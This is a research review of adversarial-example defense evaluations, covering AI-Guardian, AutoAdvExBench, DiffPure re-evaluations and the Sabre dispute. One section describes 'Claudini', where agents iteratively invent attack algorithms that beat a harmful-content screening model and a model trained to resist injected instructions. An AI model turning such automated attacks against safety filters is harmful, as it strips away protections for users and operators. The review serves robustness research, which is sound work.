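Language models made it possible to automate a different part of the work, the programming. AI-Guardian was a defense published in 2023 at IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) attacked it without writing any of the code himself. He instructed GPT-4, OpenAI's language model at the time, to implement every attack algorithm. The attack left AI-Guardian no more robust than an undefended model.

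GPT-4 sometimes produced working code from ambiguous instructions faster than Carlini could have written it, but he had already seen warning signs in the original evaluation, and he decided what to try. The case shows that a language model could write code for an expert in 2023. It offers little evidence about automating the expert's judgement, which Tramèr and colleagues had said was impossible.

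### AutoAdvExBench

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether AI agents can break defenses without a human expert. They gave agents the code of a defense, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images, and asked for adversarial versions of the images. They point out that researchers rarely regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so published attacks tend to cover eight, ten or thirteen defenses at once. A capable agent could test the many defenses that researchers have little reason to study individually.

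The benchmark started from more than 600,000 papers, which were filtered down to 211 distinct defenses with public code. Most of these did not work even after several hours of effort, usually because of outdated libraries or missing instructions. The final benchmark contains 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defenses from a self-study course, which are real defenses rewritten to be short and easy to read.

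The agent worked in four stages, and its best run on the 51 real implementations shows where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and read its output | 31 |
| Make the whole computation differentiable | 22 |
| Succeed with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Succeed with a full iterative attack | 11 |

The agent failed on twenty defenses at the first stage, which is ordinary software work. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. The last stages required more insight. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent could follow the gradient but did not identify why this failed to produce a successful attack. Giving it a published attack on the same defense helped little.

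The conference version, published in July 2025, has higher scores from newer models. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in the final *AutoAdvExBench* paper, reported these success rates:

| Attacker | Real implementations | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two Claude models score almost the same on the exercises, but the newer one breaks more than twice as many real defenses. Scores on tidy exercises are therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent handles research code. Newer models have long since surpassed all the models tested, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what agents can do today.

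An attack succeeds on the benchmark if it pushes accuracy below half of the clean accuracy. This differs slightly from a break in the other cases because it ignores what the defenders claimed. By this standard, one fast form of adversarial training tested by Croce and Hein, with 86.11% clean accuracy, would count as broken, though its robust accuracy of 41.47% was less than five points below the claimed 46.19%. The new training loss, when combined with adversarial training, had 80.89% clean accuracy and would count as unbroken, even though its robust accuracy of 43.48% was more than eleven points below the claimed 55.0%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings, so an agent's success doesn't settle whether the original defense works.

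A major advantage of this scoring is that the agent submits images, so evaluators can easily check its successes. Its failures are much weaker evidence. If the agent fails because it got stuck on an old software library, that is no evidence that the defense is robust.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

The most recent evidence concerns language models rather than image classifiers. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invent attack algorithms. An agent receives the code and results of more than thirty published attacks. It then writes a new attack, tests it within a fixed computing budget, studies the result and tries again, about a hundred times per run. Against a model that screens messages for harmful content, the best resulting algorithm succeeded on 80% of new cases, compared with 48% for the best published attack. Against a second model, trained to resist instructions hidden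 in the text it processes, an agent's algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier algorithm.

Only the first of these is strictly an adaptive attack, because the agent developed it against the model it was meant to defeat. The agent developed the second on three unrelated models, and it worked on the new target without adjustment. The second is therefore closer to AutoAttack, a strong general-purpose attack, except that a machine designed it.

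Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning parts of existing attacks, and new ideas were rare. Without the library of earlier methods, the agents did far worse. This is consistent with what Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 and Yao and colleagues assumed in 2021, that strong attacks mostly use known parts and the skill lies in choosing and fitting them. If so, the work suits automated search much better than the claim that it "cannot be automated" implies. *Claudini* proposes this kind of search as a minimum test for defenses, the role Croce and Hein had proposed for AutoAttack.

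In the *Claudini* experiments, people fixed the loss in advance, and the agents looked for better ways to minimise it. The choice of loss is important, and several of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study had survived earlier tests only because the defenders had chosen a bad one. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* did not have the loss chosen for them and still broke up to 37% of real implementations, so the strong form of the 2020 claim is wrong. A new run of that benchmark could show how often current agents can find the right loss for an unfamiliar defense.

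## Diffusion purification: several groups and several numbers for one defense

The DiffPure defense uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to clean each image before an ordinary classifier labels it. In 2022, its developers reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10. Other groups have since published much lower figures, down to about 10%, for the same defense, dataset and perturbation bound. Most of these numbers can be correct at once because evaluators make different choices when they test the defense. Attacking DiffPure takes so much computation that they have to cut it somewhere, and because the defense is random and its answer for the same image can vary, they also have to decide how many answers to count.

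### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion models learn to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, took such a model ready-trained and put it in front of a classifier. DiffPure processes an image x in three steps:

1. Mix in random noise: x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α sets the proportion.
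2. Remove the noise gradually. At each small step, a neural network estimates the noise, and the program subtracts part of it and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Classify the result.

For CIFAR-10, the defense uses 100 denoising steps and an α of about 0.9. On a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, five times the largest change an attacker may make under a bound of 8/255. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the model should then rebuild a clean picture. More noise would mask the perturbation better, but it would also erase the object the classifier has to recognise.

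Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but not that they are close enough at the noise level DiffPure uses. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) later argued in *ADBM* that the distributions often still differ noticeably.

### What DiffPure claimed

| Dataset and bound | Classifier | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64% |
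| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.58% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 80.60% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 40.93% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | DeiT-S | 43.18% |

These figures come from AutoAttack on 512 images, with each gradient averaged over 20 random noise draws (expectation over transformation, or EoT). On CIFAR-10 with the smaller WideResNet, DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained model that used no extra data by 5.44 points. Nie and colleagues also claimed that DiffPure should withstand unfamiliar attacks because it isn't trained against any attack, whereas adversarial training mostly protects against the kind used in training.

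In one of their own experiments, robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when they replaced the random denoising process with a deterministic one. They suggested that randomness made the defense stronger, but the drop could equally mean that randomness had made the attack weaker.

### Four ways to compute the gradient

To compute a gradient through DiffPure, an attacker has to work backwards through all 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a deep neural network. The standard method keeps every intermediate result in memory, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps on a GPU with 40 gigabytes. Evaluators have tried four ways around this limit:

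- **BPDA** treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged, so the attacker only needs the classifier's gradient.
- **The adjoint method** solves a second equation that retraces the denoising backwards and carries the gradient along. It needs little memory and is exact in theory, but numerical errors can build up along the way.
- **A surrogate process** removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, which fit in memory. The gradient is exact for the shorter process and approximate for the real one.
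- **Checkpointing** stores only the images between steps and recomputes each step on the way back. The gradient is exact if the program is correct, at the cost of extra computation.

BPDA worked well against many earlier defenses that clean up images, but it does badly against diffusion purifiers. It computes gradients as if the purifier did nothing. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares purifiers on clean images and finds that blurring and JPEG compression barely change a picture, while diffusion purifiers alter its structure, which makes BPDA's approximation a poor one for them. Nie and colleagues measured 81.40% robust accuracy under BPDA, more than ten points above their result with adjoint gradients.

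Randomness multiplies the computation an attack needs. An attack with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step purifies each image 4,000 times. At 100 runs of the denoising network per purification, that takes 400,000 runs, not counting the backward passes that compute gradients.

### Lee and Kim change the gradient and the attack

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint gradients with surrogate gradients and AutoAttack with PGD. They used 200 attack steps and 20 noise draws on 512 images, and averaged the results over five runs. Robust accuracy fell to 46.84% with the smaller WideResNet and 51.13% with the larger one.

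Their intermediate results on the smaller network show that neither change alone would have produced the full drop in robust accuracy. PGD with adjoint gradients left 74.38%, and switching to surrogate gradients lowered that by more than 27 points. AutoAttack with surrogate gradients left 63.60%, almost 17 points more than PGD with the same gradients.

AutoAttack's weakness is probably that some of its successes are lucky. It may stop optimising an image after one success, and new noise can then restore the right label, as apparently happened with *Ensemble everything everywhere*. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) avoids this by continuing to optimise every image, including those the model already misclassifies.

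Lee and Kim also found that DiffPure can make an adversarially trained classifier less robust, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported that it made such classifiers more robust. Under the new attack, one of these classifiers had 69.03% robust accuracy alone and 58.24% with DiffPure.

Their attack was less successful elsewhere. Under the L2 bound, it left the smaller network with 79.45% robust accuracy, slightly more than the original test had. On ImageNet, it lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy only from 40.93% to 38.71%, but they ran just 20 attack steps there. They also proposed an improved purifier and reported that it beat adversarial training on ImageNet, 42.15% to 39.11%. A 20-step attack is weak support for that ranking, because short attacks can reverse rankings, as they did with adversarial logit pairing.

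### Exact gradients lead to similar results

Kang and colleagues used a form of checkpointing and added a second term to the loss to limit vanishing and exploding gradients. The term pushes each partly denoised image away from its counterpart in the noising process, which gives the attack a signal from the middle of the computation. With 100 attack steps and 20 noise draws, the attack reduced accuracy to 46.88% on the smaller network and 45.31% on the larger one. It was also much stronger than Lee and Kim's attack under the L2 bound, where it reduced accuracy to 64.06% on the smaller network, and on ImageNet, where it reduced accuracy to 28.13% on ResNet-50.

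Kang and colleagues say that they averaged three runs on 512 images. However, all fifteen accuracies they give for their attack in the main CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons are multiples of 1/128, when rounded to two decimals. Single runs on 64 or 128 images would produce this pattern, but averages of three runs on 512 images would be very unlikely to. If the samples were that small, the standard errors would be about 4 to 6 percentage points instead of 2.

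Li and colleagues ran plain PGD with checkpointing, using 200 attack steps, 20 noise draws and 512 images. They measured 45.83% over three runs, apparently on the larger network. Doubling the noise draws gave 45.64%, and doubling the attack steps gave 46.16%. These differences are well within the variation between runs, so more computation would have done little to strengthen this attack.

Their results also help explain the original experiment with deterministic denoising. Li and colleagues measured 45.83% for the random version and 41.21% for a deterministic one, a gap of less than 5 points, compared with 31 in the original test. Most of the apparent benefit of randomness had come from its effect on the attack.

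### Errors in programs that should be exact

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) examined earlier programs for computing exact gradients and found several mistakes. One concerned rounding. A common software library converts the time variable of the diffusion process to a different number format. If the attack program doesn't do the same when it recomputes a step, the denoiser runs at a slightly different time than before. These discrepancies accumulate, and over the usual 100 steps the error was as large as the gradient itself, although the paper measured this on a single image.

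Another mistake affected guided purifiers, which compare the image they are rebuilding with the original input at every step. When computing the gradient, earlier programs left out the input's influence through these comparisons.

Using corrected gradients, ten attack steps and 128 noise draws, Kassis and colleagues measured 48.05% robust accuracy on the smaller network, with one final purification of each of 256 images. They present this as a large improvement on earlier attacks, and it is one compared with the 62.11% they quote from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which used exact gradients with AutoAttack. But Lee and Kim had already measured 46.84%, which Kassis and colleagues list as 48.28%. The standard error on 256 images is 3 points, so the new result is indistinguishable from Lee and Kim's. With corrected gradients, the attack needed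 ten steps where others had needed 100 or 200, but it did not reduce accuracy under a single purification below what Lee and Kim had found.

### One answer, many answers or a vote

Kassis and colleagues' much lower figures come mainly from a different way of scoring. DiffPure classifies each image after a single random purification. If each run has a probability p of giving a wrong label, an evaluator can report the accuracy of one run, 1 − p, or the chance that all of n runs are right, (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator can also score the majority vote of n runs. The table compares these scores for two invented images and 11 runs.

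| Chance of error per run | One run right | All 11 runs right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 9% | 99% |
| 60% | 40% | Below 0.01% | 25% |

Even a fairly stable image looks vulnerable if every run must classify it correctly. Voting across runs moves each image's result towards its more common outcome.

On the larger network, with ten runs, Kassis and colleagues found a robust accuracy of 17.19% when any error counted against the defense and 39.45% under a majority vote. They justify the stricter rule by noting that someone sending spam or phishing messages can submit the same input repeatedly. A login system that blocks the user after a few failures allows fewer attempts.

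Two details make the 17.19% harder to compare with the older figures. First, the evaluators ran these tests at every one of up to 100 attack steps and stopped at the first success, so the attacker had up to 1,000 chances to succeed by luck. Even with one run per step, accuracy was 35.16%, probably because the attacker still had many chances. Second, they measured the clean accuracy of 89.06% from a single run. It would be lower if ten runs all had to be right, because purification sometimes spoils unattacked images too.

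Majority voting changes the defense itself and seems to help. With 128 votes, accuracy rose to 47.7%, even though the attack also had 128 noise draws for its gradients. Ten votes add little delay, since on one A100 GPU, purifying one copy of an image took 5.3 seconds and purifying ten in parallel took 6.5 seconds. Purifying 128 copies took 26.5 seconds.

### The figures side by side

All results below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ bound of 8/255. "Small" means WideResNet-28-10 and "large" means WideResNet-70-16. The accuracies are percentages.

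| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack steps, noise draws | Scoring | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, BPDA | Purifier ignored | – | One run | 81.40 | – |
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | Adjoint | –, 20 | One run | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| Lee and Kim, AutoAttack | Surrogate | – | One run | 63.60 | 66.06 |
| Lee and Kim, PGD | Surrogate | 200, 20 | One run | 46.84 | 51.13 |
| Kang and colleagues | Exact, extra loss | 100, 20 | One run | 46.88 | 45.31 |
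| Li and colleagues | Exact | 200, 20 | One run | – | 45.83 |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Exact | – | One run | 62.11 | – |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | Exact | – | Any error in 20 final runs | 56.25 | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | 10, 128 | One run | 48.05 | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | 20, 10 | Any error in 20 final runs | 30.86 | 35.16 |
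| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | 100, 10 | Any error in 10 runs | – | 17.19 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | 100, 10 | Majority of 10 | – | 39.45 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | 100, 128 | Majority of 128 | – | 47.7 |

Four groups, each computing gradients differently, measured 45% to 48% for a single run, apart from Lee and Kim's 51.13% on the larger network. Kassis and colleagues attribute the 62.11%, the exception among the later results, to faulty gradients. But it is also very close to the 63.60% that Lee and Kim measured with AutoAttack, so the choice of attack may explain much of the difference.

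Faulty gradients better explain some of the other gaps. When any error in 20 final runs counted, the corrected program reduced accuracy on the smaller network from 56.25% to 30.86%. Kassis and colleagues also re-ran DiffHammer, a 2024 attack written for diffusion purifiers. It had left accuracy at 22.66% on the larger network when any error in ten runs counted, and with corrected gradients it left 10.16%. Their own standard attack left 17.19%, a difference of 18 images out of 256. They dismiss such differences as random variation and argue that special attacks like DiffHammer are counterproductive. The results for guided purification partly support them, but for DiffPure under this scoring rule, DiffHammer gave the tighter limit on robustness.

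The samples stay so small because the attacks take so long to compute. Kassis and colleagues report that one attack step on one image takes about 17 seconds with ten noise draws. At that speed, 100 steps on 256 images take about five days on one GPU if no attack stops early, and the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take more than six months.

### How later defenses use the numbers

The abstract of the DiffPure paper still calls its results state of the art and ahead of adversarial training, often by a large margin. On CIFAR-10, the re-evaluations reversed that ranking. In Lee and Kim's comparison for the smaller network, the best adversarially trained model without extra data had 63.38% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, over 16 points higher than DiffPure's under PGD.

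Three of DiffPure's developers also worked on DensePure, a 2022 method that uses diffusion models to obtain certified robustness. Two of their DensePure co-authors, Dawn Song and Bo Li, later attacked DiffPure in *DiffAttack*. Kassis and colleagues note that certified guarantees cover only small perturbations and need thousands of noise samples per image.

Several later papers treat the original figure with caution. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) quotes 70.64% but adds that later experiments found such gains to be overestimated. Li and colleagues re-tested DiffPure before proposing their own purifier, and report an average improvement of 4.4 points over DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under their stricter attack. Their purifier's score under that attack is still lower than the 71% originally reported for DiffPure.

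Other papers have adopted the corrections less fully. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) cites Lee and Kim's advice on evaluation but says that guidance improves purification. Lee and Kim had found the opposite for GDMP, an early guided purifier, whose robust accuracy was 38.44% without guidance and 24.06% with it. MimicDiffusion, a guided defense published in 2024, reported 92.67%. It starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so a program that ignores the guidance gradient gives the attacker almost no information. Kassis and colleagues included that gradient and measured 25.78% under a majority vote of 128.

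They also designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, which random noise hides less well. It reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. The attack limits a measure of perceived difference instead of the change to each pixel, so these results do not lower the figures for 8/255, but they are evidence against the claim that DiffPure protects against unfamiliar attacks.

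At least one newer defense has adopted this test. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for a version of DiffPure under the smooth attack and substantially more for its own purifier. It also tests its own defense on images made to attack the DiffPure version, which is a sensible way to check whether the direct attack was too weak.

### The best current limit

For DiffPure as proposed, with one purification per image and an L∞ bound of 8/255, the best-supported upper limit on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy is about 46%. Li and colleagues measured 45.83% on what appears to be the larger network, and Lee and Kim measured 46.84% on the smaller one. Kang and colleagues reported a slightly lower 45.31%, but the doubt about their sample size matters more than a difference of half a point. Sampling error on 512 images gives a rough 95% interval of 42% to 50%, so the 71% originally reported is far too high.

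How far the true figure lies below 46% is much less certain. Li and colleagues found no benefit from a longer attack of the same kind, but a different attack might still succeed more often. DiffHammer with corrected gradients gives the best upper limits so far, 10.16% if an attacker may try repeatedly, as in Kassis and colleagues' test, and 38.28% for a majority vote of ten. The groups could next run their attacks on the same images and pool the results, which would take less computation than another attack. Repeatedly purifying the saved images would show which attack does best on each one, without computing any new gradients.

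## Sabre: a defense whose code changed after each break

Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented the defense Sabre in May 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer-security conference. Carlini had already broken two versions of it, each time by changing one line of code. After the first break, the defenders released new code with a component that their paper had not described, and after the second they changed the code again. Carlini broke this third version within a week of the conference. The published figures may therefore describe a different defense from the one he attacked.

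### Cleaning the input before classification

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defense that, like DiffPure, cleans each input before an ordinary classifier labels it. A machine-written summary of the conference talk describes two stages. Spectral filtering first separates an input into coarse and fine patterns, much as an equaliser separates low notes from high ones, and suppresses some of these patterns. A neural network then reconstructs the input. This is meant to give the classifier features that stay the same whether or not someone has tampered with the image.

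According to the summary, Sabre closes the gap between clean and robust accuracy, works on several types of data and needs little computation, even when the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. This is an ambitious claim, since the gap averaged 34 points across the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench*.

Two of the paper's results looked wrong to Carlini before he ran any code. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the paper reported that Sabre kept over 60% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5. In another set of results, accuracy was higher under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%).

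### Why 60% is impossible at ε = 0.5

MNIST pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and most papers use a bound of 0.3. A black pixel can then rise to at most 0.3 and a white one can fall no lower than 0.7, so people can still read the digit. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can erase it. Take a picture in which every pixel has the value 0.5. For any image x and any pixel i, the value xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so

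|xᵢ − 0.5| ≤ 0.5

The solid grey picture is therefore within the bound for every image in the dataset. An attacker can submit it in place of every image, without computing a gradient or knowing anything about the model. If the model labels the grey picture "7", it is right only for the images that originally showed a 7. With ten classes of equal size, that gives an accuracy of 10%.

Randomness doesn't help the defense. If the model gives the grey picture label k with probability qₖ, its expected accuracy is

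(q₀ + q₁ + … + q₉) / 10 = 1/10

because the probabilities add up to 1. (The MNIST classes are not quite equal in size. The most common digit in the test set, 1, makes up about 11% of it, so a model that always answers "1" would score slightly more than 10%.)

Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, concludes that a higher figure at this bound can only come from a mistake in the evaluation. The argument holds for every model and defense, so a reviewer could have used it without understanding how Sabre works.

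A similar limit applies at smaller bounds to any two images of different classes that differ by at most 2ε at every pixel. The image halfway between them is within ε of both, and the model can't label it correctly for both. Two MNIST digits nearly always differ by close to 1 at some pixel, because one has ink where the other has none, so the limit hardly matters at ε = 0.3 and becomes severe only near 0.5. The impossible result therefore doesn't prove that Sabre's accuracy at 0.3 was wrong. But an attack that does so much worse than a plain grey image is a very poor search, and there is little reason to trust its results at other bounds.

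### Warning signs on the 2019 checklist

Carlini and colleagues had made the grey-picture argument five years earlier in their paper on evaluating defenses, much of which is a checklist. They sort their recommendations into three groups: severe flaws that can invalidate a claim, common pitfalls that can hide a weak defense, and checks that apply only to some evaluations. They included each item because it would have revealed the problem in several faulty evaluations they knew of.

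They also warn readers not to follow the list mechanically, because a completely ineffective defense may satisfy every item and some of the strongest defenses do not. Failing a check is a reason to look for a mistake in the attack. Four of the recommendations apply directly to Sabre.

| Recommendation | What happened with Sabre |
|---|---|
| With high distortion, accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing | Over 60% on MNIST at ε = 0.5, where guessing gives 10% |
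| A larger perturbation bound should make the attack more successful | 83% accuracy without an attack, 94% under attack |
| Consider BPDA for components that have no useful gradient | The first code release used it where it did harm, and the second omitted it where the attack needed it |
| Release the code and model used for the paper's evaluation | Successive releases contained different defenses |

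Readers could have checked the first two from the paper alone. The second follows from the definition of robust accuracy. An unchanged image is always within the bound, so any image the model misclassifies without an attack already counts as not robust. Robust accuracy therefore can never exceed clean accuracy, and 83% was an upper limit on Sabre's robust accuracy before anyone had attacked it.

The defenders said that Sabre's accuracy had risen because it removes noise from its inputs. The model may well have done better on attacked images than on clean ones, since a system built to remove noise might handle noisy images better. But as Carlini replies, an attack that returned the original image would then have been stronger than the attacks in the paper. The defenders' explanation concerns why the attack failed and gives no reason to believe that 94% was close to the true robust accuracy.

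### The first break: a substitute that hid the gradient

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced the problem to the evaluation code. The defenders' program attacked Sabre by applying BPDA, the substitute-gradient method, to the cleaning process. The BPDA wrapper specifies no substitute, so it apparently computed gradients as if the whole process returned the image unchanged.

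Sabre's cleaning process had a usable gradient, but BPDA's substitute kept the attack from using it. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier has a slope of 5 for a fine pattern and 2 for a coarse one, and that the filter removes the fine pattern completely but lets 90% of the coarse one through. Under BPDA, the attack uses slopes of 5 and 2, so it mostly adds the fine pattern, which the filter then removes. The real slopes through the filter and classifier together are 0 and 1.8, so an attack that follows them concentrates on the coarse pattern.

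Carlini deleted the wrapper and changed nothing else. Robust accuracy fell to 0%.

The wrapper affects only the gradient, so Sabre gives each image the same label with or without it. A white-box attacker may compute gradients in any way that works, so the edit to the defenders' program changed the attack but not the defense. The attack's other settings, including the bound, stayed the same.

### The second break: rounding with a gradient in the wrong direction

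The defenders replied that their first release had been incomplete and published a new version. Carlini accepts that code cleaned up for release may contain mistakes, but he objected that the new version did more than fix a mistake, because it added a component that did not appear in the paper.

That component rounds pixel values to a precision that depends on ε. The formula in the code amounts to rounding to the nearest whole number if ε is 0.08 or more, and to the nearest tenth if ε is smaller.

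On MNIST with ε = 0.3, rounding to whole numbers can provide protection. An attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, but rounding restores both to their original values. The attacker can then exploit only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes. Because rounding can have such a large effect, the paper's description of the method should include it.

On CIFAR-10 the same component gives much less protection. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, it rounds to the nearest tenth. A pixel value of 0.43 becomes 0.4, but if the attacker raises it to 0.46, it becomes 0.5. Rounding has turned a change of 0.03 into one of 0.1, more than three times the bound. If pixel values are spread evenly, the attacker can push about 63% of them across a rounding threshold.

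An attack needs a gradient to choose which pixels to change, and ordinary rounding has no useful one. The new code therefore used a special rounding function that does have a gradient, but that gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. If raising a pixel would make the classifier more likely to err, but the rounding function's gradient is negative where its output actually rises, the overall gradient has the wrong sign and PGD lowers the pixel instead. This makes the classifier less likely to err, and more steps weaken the attack further.

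This time Carlini added a BPDA wrapper that treated the rounding step as having a slope of 1. This is a good approximation because, over distances much larger than the gap between rounded values, the rounded value rises about as much as the original. Robust accuracy fell to what Carlini calls "below baseline levels".

A gradient in the wrong direction might also explain why Sabre scored higher under attack (94%) than without one (83%). The defenders said the release was incomplete, which implies that the paper's experiments included the rounding step. If they did, the attack may have made images easier to classify.

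The code also suggests a different explanation. The program takes ε as a setting, and in the second release, setting it to zero switches the rounding off. If the defenders measured clean accuracy with ε at zero and robust accuracy with ε at the value used in the attack, the two figures come from different classifiers. The operator of a deployed defense cannot know how large a change an attacker has made, so they would have to pick one setting and keep it. Both accuracies should be measured at that setting.

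### Later versions

Carlini sent the second attack to the defenders in late March 2024. They replied that the rounding fix was incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. He received the new code two months later. It changed about 300 lines, which the paper again did not describe, and Carlini reduced robust accuracy to 0% by disabling one line during the attack.

Disabling a line corrects the gradient, but it also means the attack runs on a slightly different model from the real one. This is still fair under a white-box threat model, because attackers can build adversarial examples on any simplified copy as long as the examples then fool the complete defense. Dhillon and Carlini relied on the same principle when they evaluated stochastic activation pruning using gradients from a network without the pruning.

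Carlini wrote that there was "nothing new to learn from this third break" and stopped describing the attacks in his blog post. The final version of his paper, which he posted on 1 July, includes the third break.

### The defenders' reply

Diallo and Patras do not appear to have published a response of their own. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* includes their reply, and Carlini's post describes other parts of the correspondence, so readers can find their arguments only in their critic's publications.

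Sabre's developers said they left the rounding step out of the paper because it was not fundamental to the method and a conference paper has limited space. Carlini and colleagues had themselves acknowledged that it can be difficult to fit every detail of a defense into a conference paper, and that readers can treat the source code as the definitive reference. But the first public code didn't contain the step either. The space argument is also weak because the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy allowed 13 pages of text and 5 more for references and appendices, and one sentence would have been enough to say that the defense rounds its inputs.

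Carlini replies that the first break counts against Sabre as published if the rounding step isn't necessary, and that the paper should have described the step if it is. Even if the defenders called the step a routine precaution, needed in practice but outside the main idea, the method described in the paper would not produce the reported accuracy on its own, so the first break would still count against the description that other researchers have to work from.

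The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues hold that running well-known attacks at their default settings is not enough, however strong those attacks were against earlier defenses. Diallo and Patras can define the term differently, but this doesn't affect the first break. Carlini used their own attack and repaired its gradient, so a definition that excluded his attack would also exclude their original test.

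The reply also appealed to the limits of Sabre's threat model. This kind of objection is legitimate, since an attack at ε = 0.5 does not break a defense that makes no claim at that bound. But the figure of over 60% was a sign that the attack used throughout the paper didn't work, not the break itself, and it is evidence about the attack whether or not the defense claims robustness at that bound. The one-line changes did not enlarge the bound or give the attacker any knowledge beyond the white-box access that Sabre was supposed to withstand.

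The defenders had a stronger objection to Carlini's use of GPT-4 as a critic of their paper. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, GPT-4's reading of the accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 92.66%, while Carlini's own post gives "over 60%". A language model's opinion of a paper is weak evidence, particularly when its numbers differ from those of the person quoting it. But both figures are far above 10%, and the case against Sabre doesn't depend on GPT-4, because it rests on a short proof and code that anyone can run.

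### Six weeks of emails and an appeal to the chairs

As Tramèr and colleagues had done in 2020, Carlini contacted the defenders before publishing. After sending them the second attack, he emailed six times in six weeks to ask for the promised fix, a description of it, or where it appeared in the paper, but received none of these. He then asked the conference's program chairs, who oversee the selection of papers, to help him get the information. After several exchanges, he still had nothing he could evaluate.

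On 6 May, two weeks before the conference opened, Carlini published the attack paper and the blog post. The post is unusually blunt. He wrote that several people he respects had tried to talk him out of it. He apologised to the reviewers, who are unpaid volunteers, but insisted that they should have noticed the impossible claims. He also pointed out that S&P had accepted another defense with impossible claims, AI-Guardian, the year before.

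Diallo presented Sabre on the second day of the conference, and Carlini received the missing code about a week later. The publicity may have helped, since private requests had failed for six weeks and the code came three weeks after the post, but the defenders may also have needed that long to finish it.

The chairs' limited response may be partly because the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's detailed procedures cover the period before publication. Authors can answer reviewers' questions during the review, and the conference prints a meta-review with every accepted paper, giving the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. The authors may add a response of up to 500 words. A committee that had noticed the result at ε = 0.5 could have recorded its doubts in the meta-review, but Carlini's evidence came after the paper was accepted. An evaluator who finds a fault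 at that stage has to rely on the chairs' goodwill or publish the evidence elsewhere.

Carlini also asked why he was the one doing this work. Few people could break a defense when he started, but he estimates that hundreds or thousands now can. He offered to buy dinner for the next person to break an adversarial example defense from one of four top security conferences before he publishes his own attack. The offer excludes machine-learning conferences because they accept too many papers on these defenses.

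In November 2025, dblp still listed Diallo and Patras's paper on pages 2901 to 2919 of the 2024 proceedings, with no sign of the dispute and no mark of a retraction. The "AI review" in the machine-written summary of the talk calls Sabre "a genuinely impactful and well-engineered defense" and mentions none of the breaks.

### Which version a claim belongs to

Whether Carlini's 0% contradicts Sabre's published accuracy depends on what the published figures are taken to describe. If they describe the method in the paper, the first code release is a fair test, because the rounding step it lacked was missing from the paper too. With stochastic activation pruning, by contrast, the evaluators overlooked an averaging step that the paper did mention, in a single sentence.

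Alternatively, the figures can be read as describing only the exact program that produced them. This more literal reading favours the defenders, who said that the first release was not that program. Carlini's first result would then hold only for the released code, much as the 0.6% for adversarial logit pairing held only for a released model. But nobody could check the figures until the original program was public. This reading also doesn't justify the result at ε = 0.5, which no program could have obtained with a working attack.

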